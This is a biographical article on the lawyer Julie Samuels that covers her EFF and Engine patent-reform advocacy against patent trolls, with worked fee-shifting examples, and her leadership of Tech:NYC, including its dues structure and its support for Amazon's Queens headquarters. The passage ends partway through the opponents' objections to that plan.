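# Julie Samuels: From EFF Patent Lawyer to Chief Executive of Tech:NYC

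## Her training, early career and the organisations she has worked for

Julie Samuels is an American lawyer who heads Tech:NYC, a nonprofit membership organisation that represents technology companies and investors in New York. She became known for campaigning against abusive patent lawsuits at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that defends civil liberties in digital technology. She then ran Engine, a nonprofit that advocates for startups in policy debates. More recently she has taken part in the dispute over New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models.

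She has argued about technology law for three quite different kinds of employer: a group funded by donations, an advocacy group for startups, and an organisation that collects dues from some of the largest companies in the world.

| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Journalism student at the University of Illinois; intern at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications |
| Before law school | Assistant editor at National Journal Group, Washington; legislative assistant at the Media Coalition, New York |
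| 2005 | Law degree, Vanderbilt University |
| Between 2005 and 2010 | Litigator at Loeb & Loeb and at Sonnenschein Nath & Rosenthal, Chicago |
| By December 2010 to early 2014 | Staff attorney, later senior staff attorney, EFF |
| Early 2014 to about 2016 | Executive director, Engine |
| 2016 to January 2022 | Executive director, Tech:NYC |
| 2022 to early 2023 | Partner at the investment firm Hangar; board member of Tech:NYC |
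| Since February 2023 | Head of Tech:NYC again, now as president and chief executive |

### From journalism to law

Samuels studied print journalism and planned to become an economics reporter. She told the story in spring 2020 on *Broadband Conversations with Jessica Rosenworcel*, a Federal Communications Commission podcast. A professor pointed her to an internship writing about technology at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. He reasoned that technology and economics were both hard to explain, so writing about technology would be good practice. Marc Andreessen had built Mosaic, the web browser that led to Netscape, at the NCSA shortly before she arrived. In 1998 she took an undergraduate course on the First Amendment, while the American Civil Liberties Union was fighting important cases in the field. She credits the course with drawing her to the legal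 questions she has worked on since.

According to her official biography, which the Business Council of New York State publishes as *Julie Samuels*, she worked at NCSA. EFF and Engine both described that job as an internship when they hired her, and so did she in 2020. The evidence for her exact degree, a Bachelor of Science in journalism, comes only from the official biography. A 2015 conference biography, also headed *Julie Samuels*, has almost the same sentences, so it adds no independent support.

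After university she moved to Washington to work for National Journal Group, a publisher, and then to New York to work for the Media Coalition, a nonprofit. No employer has published dates for either job. Vanderbilt counts her in its law class of 2005. An American law degree normally takes three years, so both jobs probably ended by about 2002.

She then practised in Chicago at two law firms, Loeb & Loeb and Sonnenschein Nath & Rosenthal. When EFF announced her appointment, it described her work at these firms as patent and copyright litigation. Later biographies describe it as "IP and entertainment cases", where IP (intellectual property) includes both patents and copyright. One trade report, Managing IP's *Julie Samuels joins Engine from EFF*, places her practice in "Chicago and Nashville", but both EFF notices mention only Chicago. Vanderbilt, her law school, is in Nashville, so the magazine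 may have confused where she studied with where she practised.

### EFF, Engine and Tech:NYC

Samuels was working at EFF by 20 December 2010, when it presented its new intellectual property team to the press. The release listed her as a staff attorney who was already overseeing the Patent Busting Project, an effort to overturn patents that EFF thought invalid. EFF's own copy of the release is undated, but Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides of US Copyright Wars Reloading for 2011* (2010) covered it the day it came out, and Broadband Breakfast's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Names Intellectual Property Team* (2010) followed a day later. Vanderbilt Law School's alumni profile, *Make It Harder to Be a Troll!*, says she arrived "in January" but gives no year. Because the profile discusses events of 2013, a reader would naturally take this to mean January 2013, which is at least two years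 too late.

She had probably been there for some time by then. EFF was still looking for a senior copyright lawyer when it announced her hiring, and by the December release it had found one, Abigail Phillips, who had "recently joined" from Yahoo, so Samuels must have arrived first. The following autumn she was debating patent reform on New York television. CUNY TV's *Julie Samuels*, a list of her appearances on the City University's channel, includes a programme of 28 September 2011. The mistaken "January" in the Vanderbilt profile may be the month she took up a new title, the Mark Cuban Chair to Eliminate Stupid Patents, which the investor Mark Cuban had paid for in 2012, but this is a guess.

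Samuels also worked on copyright at EFF. She assisted on *Lenz v. Universal*, in which EFF represented a mother who faced a copyright complaint after posting a short video of her son dancing to a Prince song. Engadget (2013) called Samuels a staff attorney in March 2013. By 15 October she was a senior staff attorney, according to a record of a conversation about patent reform on the website of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (2013). She had trained in litigation, but in the 2020 interview she said that she drifted towards policy at EFF and found it came "much more naturally" to her.

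She left for Engine in early 2014. Engine announced her as its first executive director and as president of its two legal entities, Engine Advocacy and Engine Foundation. According to Engine, she had been on the Foundation's board since it was formed in 2012, but Managing IP reports that she had been on Engine's board since 2011. The magazine may have confused the Foundation with Engine as a whole, which dates from 2011.

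Tech:NYC began in 2016. Her biography says that she founded it, and Fred Wilson, the venture capitalist who chairs its board, also calls her the founder. But in *New Leadership At Tech:NYC*, on his blog AVC, Wilson wrote that Samuels and a group of technology leaders met in January 2016 and decided together to form an industry group. In July 2021 she announced that she would step down. Her successor, Jason Myles Clark, began on 24 January 2022, as QNS's *Southeast Queens native named incoming leader of Tech:NYC* (2022) reported, and Samuels kept a seat on the board.

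The break lasted about a year. She became a partner at Hangar, an investment firm that tries to develop technology government agencies need, and on 2 February 2023 Tech:NYC (2023) told its newsletter subscribers that she was back. She kept the Hangar partnership, and her biography now lists her as a venture partner there. At Tech:NYC she was at first president and executive director. By about the turn of 2024 the organisation was calling her president and chief executive, a title it still used in July 2026 (Tech:NYC, 2026).

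### Who paid, who governed and for whom she spoke

EFF depends on donations. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks nonprofits, lists the MacArthur, Packard, Ford and Open Society foundations among EFF's supporters. The site's political labels for EFF call for some caution, but the foundations' names are a matter of record. Individuals also give, sometimes for a single purpose. When Samuels left, EFF reported that Cuban's gift of $250,000 had funded both her title and a position for a second patent lawyer, Daniel Nazer, who then took over the title. Cuban had his own interest in the matter, because companies he had invested in were receiving patent threats.

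A board of directors governs EFF, and no company gets a vote by being a customer or member. EFF's legal director at the time, Cindy Cohn, said the team worked on behalf of "users, activists, and innovators", a broad public that has not hired EFF to speak for it. An EFF lawyer represents a particular client in court, such as the mother in *Lenz*, but outside court Samuels could take whatever position EFF thought right for the public, including against large technology companies.

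Engine had a narrower constituency. Its staff wrote economic reports, lobbied and provided what it called member services to hundreds of startups. A startup with a handful of employees can rarely spare anyone to follow a bill through Congress, and Engine offered to do that for many of them. The notice of Samuels's appointment names no funders but lists "a more substantial and diverse funding base" among her tasks, which suggests that the existing one was thin. By 2015 she was also president of Engine's board. The move left her on much the same side of the patent debate, since EFF already counted Engine among its key partners.

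Tech:NYC is funded by the companies Samuels represents. In *Tech:NYC brings back Julie Samuels as executive director*, Eisenpress (2023) put its annual budget at about $1.5 million, all of it from membership dues, which pay for research and lobbying. With 800 member companies, the average is less than $2,000 each. Eisenpress gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether a three-person startup pays less than a company such as Google.

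Tech:NYC lists about seventy board members, nearly all of them company executives or investors. Google's representative is its head of US state and local government affairs. Meta, Microsoft, Uber and Airbnb also have seats, as do many smaller New York firms. Wilson chairs the board, and Samuels sits on its executive committee. Josh Mendelsohn, the managing partner of Hangar, is also a board member, so he helps oversee Samuels at Tech:NYC and leads the firm where she has her second position.

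"At the end of the day, Tech:NYC is a trade association," Samuels told Rosenworcel. She said its work was to find out what would help member companies do well in New York and to get those companies to do something for the city and state in return. Digital.NYC, introducing an interview with her, noted that Engine had served as the model for Tech:NYC, though Engine spoke for startups and Tech:NYC represents both startups and giants. In City & State's *Tech:NYC leader reflects on tech sector's growth over the past 5 years* (2021), she called it "incredibly important" to keep the membership both as diverse and as aligned as possible, and admitted that the two aims can conflict. For a company of ten people, a rule that costs Google very little may be a serious expense, while a rule aimed only at the largest companies may be welcome. As head of the association, Samuels has to find a position that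 both kinds of member can accept or stay quiet, a constraint she did not face as a lawyer at EFF.

According to her official biography, Samuels also sits on the boards of Engine and of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, among others.

### Patents and the business of asserting them

The campaign that made her known depended on a few points of patent law. A patent is a government-granted right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In the United States it generally lasts twenty years from the date of application. In exchange, the inventor must publish how the invention works. To qualify for a patent, an invention must be new and not obvious to someone skilled in the field.

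A patent's claims, the numbered sentences at the end, define what its owner controls. Each claim is a list of elements. An imaginary claim for a method of sharing medical scans might have three: (1) store the image on one computer, (2) compress it, and (3) send it over a network to a second computer. A program that does all three infringes the claim, even if its author worked everything out alone and had never heard of the patent. A program that sends the image uncompressed does not infringe, at least on a literal reading. A company accused of infringement has two main defences. It can argue that its product lacks one of the elements, or that the patent is invalid, for example because others were already doing the same thing before the inventor applied.

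Both arguments are harder to settle for software. A claim to a mechanical part usually describes a shape or an arrangement, but a claim to software may describe little more than a result, and so can seem to cover every program that achieves it. In the Vanderbilt profile, Samuels argued that software had moved too fast for the Patent Office to judge what deserved a patent, and that companies had grown used to collecting as many patents as they could. She said many of these patents were broad and vague, and nobody could know who would end up owning them. Defenders of software patents reply that a new method of compressing an image takes as much ingenuity as a new gearbox, and that without protection a large competitor could copy a small inventor's work on the day it appeared. Their argument is weaker, and Samuels's stronger, when a claim sets out only a goal rather than a specific technique.

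A patent assertion entity buys or files patents and earns its money by demanding fees from companies it accuses of infringing them. It makes no products, and critics call such firms patent trolls. The term "non-practising entity" is more neutral but can mislead, because it also covers universities, which license their research without making anything.

"The business model is really easy, and it's really hard to fight back," Samuels said. The business usually begins with a letter alleging infringement and demanding payment, and it works because defending a patent suit is expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sender demands $50,000 and that fighting the case to judgment would cost $1 million. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers whoever wins, so even a company certain of victory would end up $950,000 worse off by fighting than by paying. If the sender posts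 the same letter to a hundred companies and forty pay, it collects $2 million before any court has looked at the patent. Two manufacturers often hold patents that cover each other's products, which makes both slow to sue, but a firm with no products can't be countersued for infringement.

It is harder to establish how common this was. According to the Vanderbilt profile, such firms threatened roughly a third of software startups, but the profile cites no survey for the figure. Settlements are also a poor guide, because a company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial whether the patent is good or bad, and a settlement leaves no ruling to show which it was.

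## The campaign against abusive patent litigation, 2011 to 2017

Congress rewrote much of American patent law in the America Invents Act of 2011. The Act created inter partes review, a procedure in which the Patent Office reconsiders whether an invention was new and not obvious, at far less cost than a trial. But the Act kept the rule that each side of a lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, and that rule became the main target of Samuels's campaign.

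### Defend Innovation and the Cuban chair

In June 2012 EFF launched a project called Defend Innovation, with Samuels in charge of its patent work. Patent Progress, a website that favours reform, listed its seven proposals:

- Software patents should last no more than five years from the date of application.
- Trolls should pay the other side's legal fees if the patent proves invalid or nobody infringed it.
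- Applicants should supply running code for each claim.
- People who arrive at an invention independently should not be liable.
- Patents and licences should be public at once, and owners should keep the records up to date.
- Damages should reflect how much of the product the patent covers.
- Congress should study whether software patents help the economy at all.

Samuels told Patent Progress that one set of rules could not suit every industry. A new drug may cost $1 billion to develop, so she could see why a company would want twenty years of protection, but she had seen no proof that programmers needed the same. She also pointed to the number of patents a company has to check. A drug is usually covered by some 20 or 30 patents, few enough for a lawyer to read, while Patent Progress estimated the number for a smartphone at 250,000.

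Some of EFF's allies thought the project too timid. In *EFF should call for the elimination of software patents*, an opinion piece for the technology site Ars Technica, Timothy B. Lee argued that EFF, a group known for its principles, gave software patents legitimacy by asking only for reform. He thought an open demand for abolition would also make smaller changes easier to pass. Samuels told him that she personally read the Supreme Court's early decisions as excluding most software patents, but she didn't believe Congress would agree. She said, "We want to push for positions that are politically feasible."

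Richard Stallman of the Free Software Foundation suggested instead leaving the patents in place but exempting any software that runs on general-purpose computers, and EFF published his proposal. EFF replied to the abolitionists that neither reform nor abolition was possible until the law treated software separately, because drug and biotechnology companies would block any change that affected them too. End Software Patents still objected, on its wiki page *Electronic Frontier Foundation*, that the project never called for abolition. In a report published a year after Samuels left, EFF moved towards its critics, counting itself among those who "question whether software patents should exist at all" (EFF, 2015).

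Late in 2012, EFF announced $500,000 in donations for the work. Mark Cuban gave half, in the gift that created Samuels's title, and Markus Persson, the creator of the video game Minecraft, gave the other $250,000. According to Vanderbilt Law School, Cuban gave an example of what had provoked him: a firm that claimed to own the idea of sending medical images over the internet and threatened both software developers and their clients.

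### The SHIELD Act and the arithmetic of fee shifting

The first bill Samuels promoted was the SHIELD Act, which Representatives Peter DeFazio and Jason Chaffetz introduced in August 2012 and again in 2013. The first version covered only computer hardware and software patents, and the second covered all patents, according to the law firm Haug Partners. Existing law let judges make the loser pay only in "exceptional" cases. Under the House of Representatives' draft, *Saving High-Tech Innovators from Egregious Legal Disputes Act of 2013* (2013), an accused company could ask the court to decide early on what sort of plaintiff it faced. The plaintiff then had to prove that it was one of the following:

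- the inventor or the patent's original owner;
- a company that had invested substantially in making or selling the product;
- a university, or an organisation that brings university technology to market.

A plaintiff that failed this test, and then lost the case, would normally pay the winner's full costs.

In a hypothetical example of what the rule would do, a patent owner demands $100,000 from a startup. Fighting the case would cost $1 million, and the startup would have an 80 per cent chance of winning. If it lost, it would also owe $500,000 in damages.

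| | Each side pays its own costs | A losing plaintiff pays the startup's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Startup's expected cost of fighting | $1 million + 20% of $500,000 = **$1.1 million** | 20% of $1.5 million = **$300,000** |
| Plaintiff's expected result, before its own legal costs | 20% of $500,000 = **gain of $100,000** | $100,000 − 80% of $1 million = **loss of $700,000** |

Even with fee shifting, the startup would do better to pay $100,000 than to spend an expected $300,000. The rule helps the startup mainly by making the threat less believable, since a plaintiff that expects to lose $700,000 has little reason to sue.

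All this assumes that the plaintiff can pay. If the plaintiff is a shell company with one patent and no money, the startup can win an order for $1 million but cannot collect it, and the results for both sides are again those in the left-hand column. The SHIELD Act addressed this by requiring a plaintiff that failed the test to post a bond large enough to cover the other side's costs before the case continued.

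*Piercing the SHIELD Act* (2012), an article on the website of an Illinois law journal, set out the main objection, which was that people with sound but uncertain claims would stop suing. On the same invented figures, a plaintiff with a 60 per cent chance of winning would expect $300,000 in damages but $400,000 in costs. The 2013 bill spared inventors and manufacturers that risk, but not anyone who bought a patent from an inventor. Such a buyer would presumably have offered less for it. The article also warned that confident parties would go to trial more often instead of settling. Samuels probably would not have objected to that, because she wanted startups to fight.

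The *Saving High-Tech Innovators from Egregious Legal Disputes Act of 2013* got no further than a House subcommittee, according to LegiScan (2013).

### Demand letters: the Senate testimony of 2013

Most patent threats never reach a court. On 7 November 2013 Samuels testified about this problem before a Senate Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection. She argued in her written statement, *Testimony of Julie P. Samuels* (2013), that Congress could regulate demand letters without changing patent law. The letters often listed patent numbers without explaining what the recipient had done wrong, and some senders enclosed a draft lawsuit. Recipients had no legal duty to answer, but might not know that.

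Her main example was MPHJ, which wrote to thousands of small businesses and demanded about $1,000 for each employee who used an ordinary office scanner. It operated through shell companies such as AdzPro and GosNel, and she knew of no lawsuit it had filed. Another firm, Innovatio, had sent demands to more than 13,000 users of Wi-Fi equipment, including coffee shops and hotels. Samuels cited the law professor Colleen Chien's estimate that patent owners made at least 100 threats for every suit they filed. She added that taking a case to a verdict could easily cost nearly $3 million.

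Samuels proposed that Congress define certain practices as unfair or deceptive, so that the Federal Trade Commission and the states could act against them. These practices included false threats of a lawsuit and letters that failed to identify the patent's owner, the claims at issue or the accused product. She also wanted patent owners who sent many letters to be required to report them to a public register, and the government to work with Trolling Effects, a database of demand letters that EFF and its partners had opened that July. She admitted that few recipients had been willing to post their letters there, for fear of attracting more, and argued that this was a reason to make reporting compulsory.

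Most of the list concerned honesty and basic information. One item went further and covered letters to businesses that the sender knew could afford neither a licence nor a defence. Under that item, a letter's legality would depend partly on the recipient's finances, and an inventor with an honest complaint against a small rival could break the law by sending one. Samuels said her proposals would present no risk to responsible licensing, but she did not explain why that was true of this item.

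### Engine and the bills of 2014 and 2015

In December 2013 the House passed a broader bill, the Innovation Act, by 325 votes to 91. Samuels moved to Engine early the next year, while the bill was pending in the Senate. The Innovation Act applied to everyone, whereas the SHIELD Act had distinguished plaintiffs by the kind of organisation they were. The loser would pay the winner's legal fees unless it could show that its position had been reasonably justified or that special circumstances made payment unjust. If a losing patent owner had no money, the winner could pursue others with an interest in the patent, a step called joinder. The bill also required more detail in the first court filing, limited early discovery (the costly exchange of documents before trial), and let courts pause a suit against a customer while the manufacturer fought its own case.

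On 3 April 2014 Apple, DuPont, Ford, General Electric, IBM, Microsoft and Pfizer launched the Partnership for American Innovation, a coalition advised by David Kappos, a former director of the Patent Office. Fortune (2014) reported that the group's message was not tied to any bill. Engine didn't believe this, and charged in *The Biggest Threat to Patent Reform*, which first ran in VentureBeat, that the coalition's only apparent purpose was to derail the Innovation Act. It cited the launch date, which was the day the Senate was due to take up reform, and argued that large patent owners profit by shutting out startups. Kappos did later oppose the 2015 version of the bill. But Robert Schmidt, another opponent of that bill, named Microsoft among its main corporate supporters, so Engine was probably wrong to assume that all seven companies wanted the same thing.

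Samuels probably wrote the attack, but this is not proven. Engine's copy has no byline. Several of its sentences reappear almost word for word in her testimony the following year, though a colleague could have drafted either text. As executive director, she was responsible for Engine's position either way.

On 7 May 2015 she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in support of the PATENT Act, a Senate bill with similar aims. Her statement, *Testimony of Julie P. Samuels* (2015), relied heavily on the experiences of individual companies. Life360, which makes a location-sharing app, had spent more than $1.5 million to win a jury trial and had no reasonable way to recover the money. Peter Braxton, the founder of the queue-skipping app Jump Rope, spent over $250,000 of his own money to win a case. The court awarded him fees, but the same opponent threatened him with further patents,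 and he gave up part of his company to pay for the defence. FindTheBest was awarded legal fees against a shell company with no assets and could not collect them. Her last example supports joinder best, since both Braxton and FindTheBest had already won fees under existing law.

The PATENT Act would have let judges award legal fees when the loser's conduct was not objectively reasonable, and make whoever was behind a shell company pay them. Samuels wanted the bill to go further, with tighter limits on discovery, cheaper reviews at the Patent Office and stronger protection for customers. She also asked for an easier way to move cases out of the Eastern District of Texas, where plaintiffs filed nearly half of all patent suits.

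Many of the bills' opponents ran small companies too. Bryan Pate told a House subcommittee in his *Statement of Bryan Pate* (2015) that his company, ElliptiGO, could not have started if the Innovation Act had been law. The company made an elliptical bicycle, had little cash and relied on patents to keep out copies. He said that if it sued a large competitor and lost, an order to pay fees would probably put it out of business. He worried even more about joinder, fearing that courts would pursue the man who had licensed him the first patent, his early investors and even senior employees, some of whom might lose their homes. He also expected foreign copyists to use the customer provision to delay his lawsuits while they kept selling.

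Schmidt (2015), speaking for small research firms in *Testimony of Robert N. Schmidt*, called joinder one-sided because it reached the backers of a losing patent owner but not those of a losing infringer. He thought the courts had already dealt with the problem. The Supreme Court had made it easier to win fee awards in *Octane Fitness* and *Highmark* in 2014, and Schmidt cited figures from Kappos showing that judges had denied only 48 per cent of fee requests up to that point in 2015. The venture capital industry's trade group opposed the legislation, but Fortune (2015) reported that more than 100 venture capitalists had signed a letter in favour of broad reform.

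Samuels answered that nothing in the PATENT Act would stop an inventor from enforcing a valid patent or making a reasonable claim. She said the bill's likely opponents were frequent plaintiffs and the lawyers who profited from litigation. This was a fair reply to anyone who said the bill would bar good claims, but it did not answer Pate. He had no business interest in litigation and worried about having to decide whether to sue before he knew what a judge would find reasonable. The remedy itself was the difficulty, because a shell company and a young startup both have almost no money. A rule that reaches the people behind the shell can also reach the people behind the startup, unless Congress draws it very narrowly.

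The House Judiciary Committee approved the Innovation Act again in June 2015, and Engine welcomed the vote in its *Statement on House Judiciary Committee Passage of Innovation Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the PATENT Act the same month. Neither bill reached a floor vote.

### What the damage figures measured

In both Senate statements, Samuels cited a figure of $29 billion a year. In 2013 she attributed it to "a congressional study", but Congress's research service had only repeated it. The source was Bessen and Meurer's *The Direct Costs from NPE Disputes* (2014), which estimated defendants' direct costs in 2011 from a survey. In 2015 she called the figure a cost to "the U.S. economy", but a settlement paid by a defendant is a gain to the patent owner. The economy as a whole loses only the lawyers' time and whatever work the dispute prevented. She also described the growth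 from $7 billion in 2005 as a 400 per cent increase, when the total had roughly quadrupled, an increase of about 314 per cent.

The estimate was shaky. Patentology (2012), a patent blog, called the method opaque and noted that the figure had no margin of error. Schwartz and Kesan's *Analyzing the Role of Non-Practicing Entities in the Patent System* (2014) criticised using a non-random sample to represent all patent disputes. Both objections are reasons to doubt Samuels's claim that the cost was "at least $29 billion", though neither shows that the true cost was small.

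Her other large figure, half a trillion dollars of lost wealth between 1990 and 2010, came from a study by Bessen, Meurer and Jennifer Ford. They measured how far listed companies' share prices fell when they were sued. Samuels told the Senate in 2015 that the victims were "largely startups and small businesses". But few startups are listed, and the three researchers reported in a Cato Institute article that most of these lawsuits named several large companies.

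Small firms did face many of the threats. Chien found that at least 55 per cent of the different companies sued by trolls had revenues under $10 million. Samuels reported this correctly in 2013, but by 2015 she was saying that 55 per cent of *suits* targeted such companies. The two shares can differ widely, because a large company sued fifty times counts only once among the different companies. Lemley and Melamed (2016) doubted that trolls were the right focus. They agreed that trolls made most patent assertions, but concluded that assertions by companies with their own products create problems at least as costly.

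### *Alice* and the testimony of 2017

While the bills stalled, the Supreme Court made bad software patents easier to defeat. In June 2014 it decided *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, which Samuels had named as the case she was watching most closely. Alice's patents covered using a computer as a trusted intermediary to ensure that both sides of a financial deal kept their promises. The justices held unanimously that implementing an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. Since then, courts have first asked whether a patent claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, they look for something inventive beyond that idea.

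A judge can often answer both questions from the patent's text, before discovery begins. In the earlier example, a startup that won at this stage would avoid spending most of the $1 million.

In 2015 Samuels told the Senate that the Supreme Court's recent decisions would do little about the many patents trolls already owned, and that only legislation could fix the unfairness of litigation. Her view had changed by 13 July 2017, when she testified to a House subcommittee as Engine's president, though she was already running Tech:NYC. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Impact of Bad Patents on American Business* (2018), the printed record of the hearing, records her saying that reformers had been wrong to treat patent quality as too hard politically. She said *Alice* had been "a lifesaver" for many startups, whose lawyers now often advised them to fight. She credited inter partes review with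 stopping MPHJ and a company that had pursued podcasters. Asked what Congress should do next, she recommended doing nothing for the moment, though her wish list included wider grounds for Patent Office reviews.

Samuels argued that these reviews were not out of control because challengers had targeted only ".002 percent" of the 2.5 million patents in force. That would be 50 patents, so she probably meant 0.2 percent, or about 5,000.

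Paul Michel, a former chief judge of the appeals court that hears patent cases, disagreed with Samuels about the state of the system. He accepted that *Alice* let judges dismiss weak cases cheaply, but he thought its standard was so vague that it left the validity of tens of thousands of patents in doubt and discouraged investment. He wanted Congress to write a clearer one. He also estimated that most patent owners could no longer afford to defend a valid patent through repeated reviews. There was less disagreement about fee shifting by then, and no witness objected when a congressman asked whether any of them opposed it for frivolous lawsuits.

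*Judge Michel tells Congress it isn’t helpful to talk about quality* (2017), published on the patent trade blog IPWatchdog, attacked Samuels more personally and referred to "her funders at Google". A companion article, *Why are these people giving testimony to Congress on patent reform?* (2017), cited Engine's tax filing for 2015, which reported more than $1.3 million spent on educational material for policymakers about patents and other subjects. The sum shows that Engine had become a substantial lobby under her leadership, but not who provided the money.

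None of the three bills became law, and in 2026 fee awards still depend on the rule for "exceptional" cases that the Supreme Court loosened in 2014. More recent proposals would mostly help patent owners. In May 2025 members of Congress reintroduced one bill to undo much of *Alice* and another to make patents harder to challenge at the Patent Office. That October the Patent Office proposed its own limits on inter partes review.

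## Building and leading Tech:NYC, 2016 to 2026

Tech:NYC launched at the start of May 2016, while Samuels was still active in the patent debate. *New York Tech Companies Are Getting a New Lobby Organization* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) listed Google, Facebook, Bloomberg, eBay, Uber and Airbnb among the group's supporters. It also mentioned that Uber and Lyft had recently fought Mayor Bill de Blasio over limits on their growth, and that Airbnb was at odds with the state's attorney general over illegal rentals.

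### Who founded it

Fred Wilson gave a more modest reason for the launch. For years a loose group of well-known founders and investors, including him, had spoken for the industry, and the same few people went to every meeting. Wilson (2016), in *Tech:NYC*, wrote that he had been working on a formal organisation since the previous autumn. He and Tim Armstrong, then AOL's chief executive, would be co-chairs, and Samuels would lead it.

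Accounts of who founded Tech:NYC differ. Built In's *Here's everything you need to know about Tech:NYC* credits Wilson and Armstrong and leaves Samuels out. In *New York's tech elite are melting down over the election of Zohran*, Fortune reporter Schwartz wrote that Samuels founded it "alongside" Wilson. Tech:NYC calls her its founder and sometimes its "founding executive director".

Wilson's post is the best evidence because he wrote it the day after the launch. He dates the start of the work to autumn 2015, some months before the January 2016 meeting with Samuels that he described in another post, so the idea was probably not hers alone. But she built the organisation and ran it day to day for its first five years, which makes "founding executive director" the safest description.

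Tech:NYC says it began with five founding members. Schwartz names Bloomberg LP, Facebook and Google as early backers. The other two were probably AOL and Wilson's firm, Union Square Ventures. Tech:NYC's list of its 2017 board includes people from all five, but it also includes someone from IBM, so this is a guess.

Samuels told Schwartz that the founders wanted to preserve Michael Bloomberg's legacy of supporting technology as mayor. De Blasio had campaigned partly against Bloomberg's closeness to the city's rich. Samuels did not go as far as saying that de Blasio's election was the reason for Tech:NYC.

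Tech:NYC was modeled on Engine, and the resemblance is clearest in its attention to startups, which could join free if they had fewer than 20 employees. Its focus on one city and its reliance on large companies made it more like sf.citi, a San Francisco group that Google, Facebook and Uber also supported.

### Dues, members and positions

Samuels described how Tech:NYC works in a podcast interview released in March 2026, Newcomer's *Can Tech Work With Zohran Mamdani?* The transcript gives the largest employers' fee as "$60 a year", an obvious error; Tech:NYC's published price list shows $60,000.

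| Company size | Annual dues |
|---|---|
| Under 20 employees | Free |
| 20 to 99 | $3,000 |
| 100 to 249 | $7,500 |
| 250 to 499 | $12,500 |
| 500 to 999 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 to 4,999 | $40,000 |
| 5,000 or more | $60,000 |

Investors pay between $2,500 and $25,000, depending on how much money they manage. Dues from 25 of the largest companies could cover the entire $1.5 million budget that Eisenpress reported in 2023. Large members probably pay for most of the work, though the price list alone can't prove it. Their fee is still small for their size. A firm with 5,000 employees pays $12 per employee, while a firm with 20 pays $150.

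Tech:NYC's reported membership rose and then fell. Samuels gave it as more than 750 companies in October 2019, and City & State put it at more than 800 in August 2021. Eisenpress still reported 800 in February 2023. By March 2026 Samuels put it at about 500, including investors, and did not explain the drop. A startup that pays nothing has little reason to cancel, so the older totals may have included companies that had closed or lost interest.

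Samuels said the board had about 60 people, somewhat fewer than the roughly 70 on Tech:NYC's December 2025 list. That list still showed Wilson as chair, but in the March interview Samuels called him the former chair, after ten years.

When asked how Tech:NYC decides which side to take, Samuels said she had no "very satisfying answer". She had worried about this while setting up the organisation, but found that members agreed far more often than she had feared. She did not mention a vote or survey. She said she tended to represent the executives, and that their employees often have different politics.

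This may explain some of the agreement. Executives and investors have more in common with each other than with their staff, and a startup on a free membership may not bother to object. Her answer was also more relaxed than in 2021, when she told City & State that her successor's biggest challenge would be keeping a diverse membership aligned.

At first Tech:NYC worked mostly on issues that directly affected its members' profits, such as data privacy and a tax on online marketplaces. Samuels said it now also works on housing, public safety, schools and transit, because companies will stay in New York only if their workers want to live there.

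Even in the early days there were exceptions. Samuels told City & State that "out the gate" Tech:NYC had sent President Trump a letter, signed by thousands of chief executives, opposing his ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. If her recollection of the number is right, most of the signatories came from outside Tech:NYC, which had about 800 members when she said this. She was equally proud of a later letter supporting state legislators' efforts to make voting easier.

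### Amazon in Queens

The largest public dispute of her first term began on 13 November 2018. Amazon had spent a year inviting cities to compete for a second headquarters, and it now chose Long Island City, in Queens, as one of two sites. The company promised 25,000 jobs by 2029 and up to 40,000 by 2034, at an average salary of $150,000. New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor de Blasio and Governor Cuomo Announce Amazon Selects Long Island City* (2018) set out what Amazon would get in return:

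| Incentive | Value | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| State tax credits | $1.2 billion | Amazon creates 25,000 jobs and invests at least $2.3 billion over ten years |
| State capital grant | $505 million | Amazon invests $3.6 billion and creates up to 40,000 jobs over 15 years |
| City credit for jobs outside Manhattan | $897 million (projected) | $3,000 a year per eligible employee for twelve years, under an existing programme |
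| City property tax reduction | $386 million (projected) | Existing programme |

Amazon's incentive package totalled just under $3 billion. The state's tax credits came to $48,000 for each of the first 25,000 jobs. About $1.3 billion of the total came from existing city programmes that Amazon qualified for by law, so only the state's $1.7 billion was a special offer.

Officials forecast $27.5 billion in new tax revenue and advertised a return of nine to one. That ratio is right only if Amazon would not have grown in New York without the deal. The company had already leased 360,000 square feet of offices in Manhattan earlier in 2018, though the Queens plan was for at least four million.

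Tech:NYC supported the plan from the first day. In its *November Newsletter*, Samuels called it a "smart choice and good deal for New York". Her main argument was that Amazon would bring skilled people to the city, and that some would later leave Amazon to start companies that would hire and train more. She also expected the project to give a former manufacturing district a new purpose and to help local schools and the residents of Queensbridge Houses, a nearby public housing development. She acknowledged that many New Yorkers had concerns, and she asked for a thorough discussion of the drawbacks.

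Tech:NYC's *Welcome to NYC, Amazon!* named some practical problems, including the state of the subway and the need for a new streetcar line. It also called New York the most fertile ground in the country for technology companies and said Amazon's choice was no surprise. That praise weakened the case for the subsidy, because if New York's workers, transit and culture were enough to attract Amazon, the state did not need to add $1.7 billion. Samuels also did not discuss how the deal might hurt her smaller members, who would have to compete with Amazon for engineers.

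Opponents objected to several different things:

- **The process.** City Council Speaker Corey Johnson complained that the negotiators had left out both the Council and the community. Johnson (2018), in *Statement by Speaker Corey Johnson Re*, wrote that "you can’t put a price on community input". Stringer (2018), in *Statement from Comptroller Stringer on Amazon HQ2*, added that Amazon would bypass the local rezoning process that other large projects had faced.
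- **The neighbourhood.** Stringer, the city's comptroller, expected crowded roads and trains and a worse shortage of affordable housing. Community groups feared that highly paid newcomers would price them out.
- **The money.** Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who was about to enter Congress, described the local reaction as "outrage", as Reints (2018), in *Amazon HQ2*, reported. She and other progressives attacked the idea of subsidising one of the world's richest companies.
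- **Labour.** Union leaders accused Amazon of hostility to unions and organised protests. The construction unions, which stood to gain work, supported the plan.

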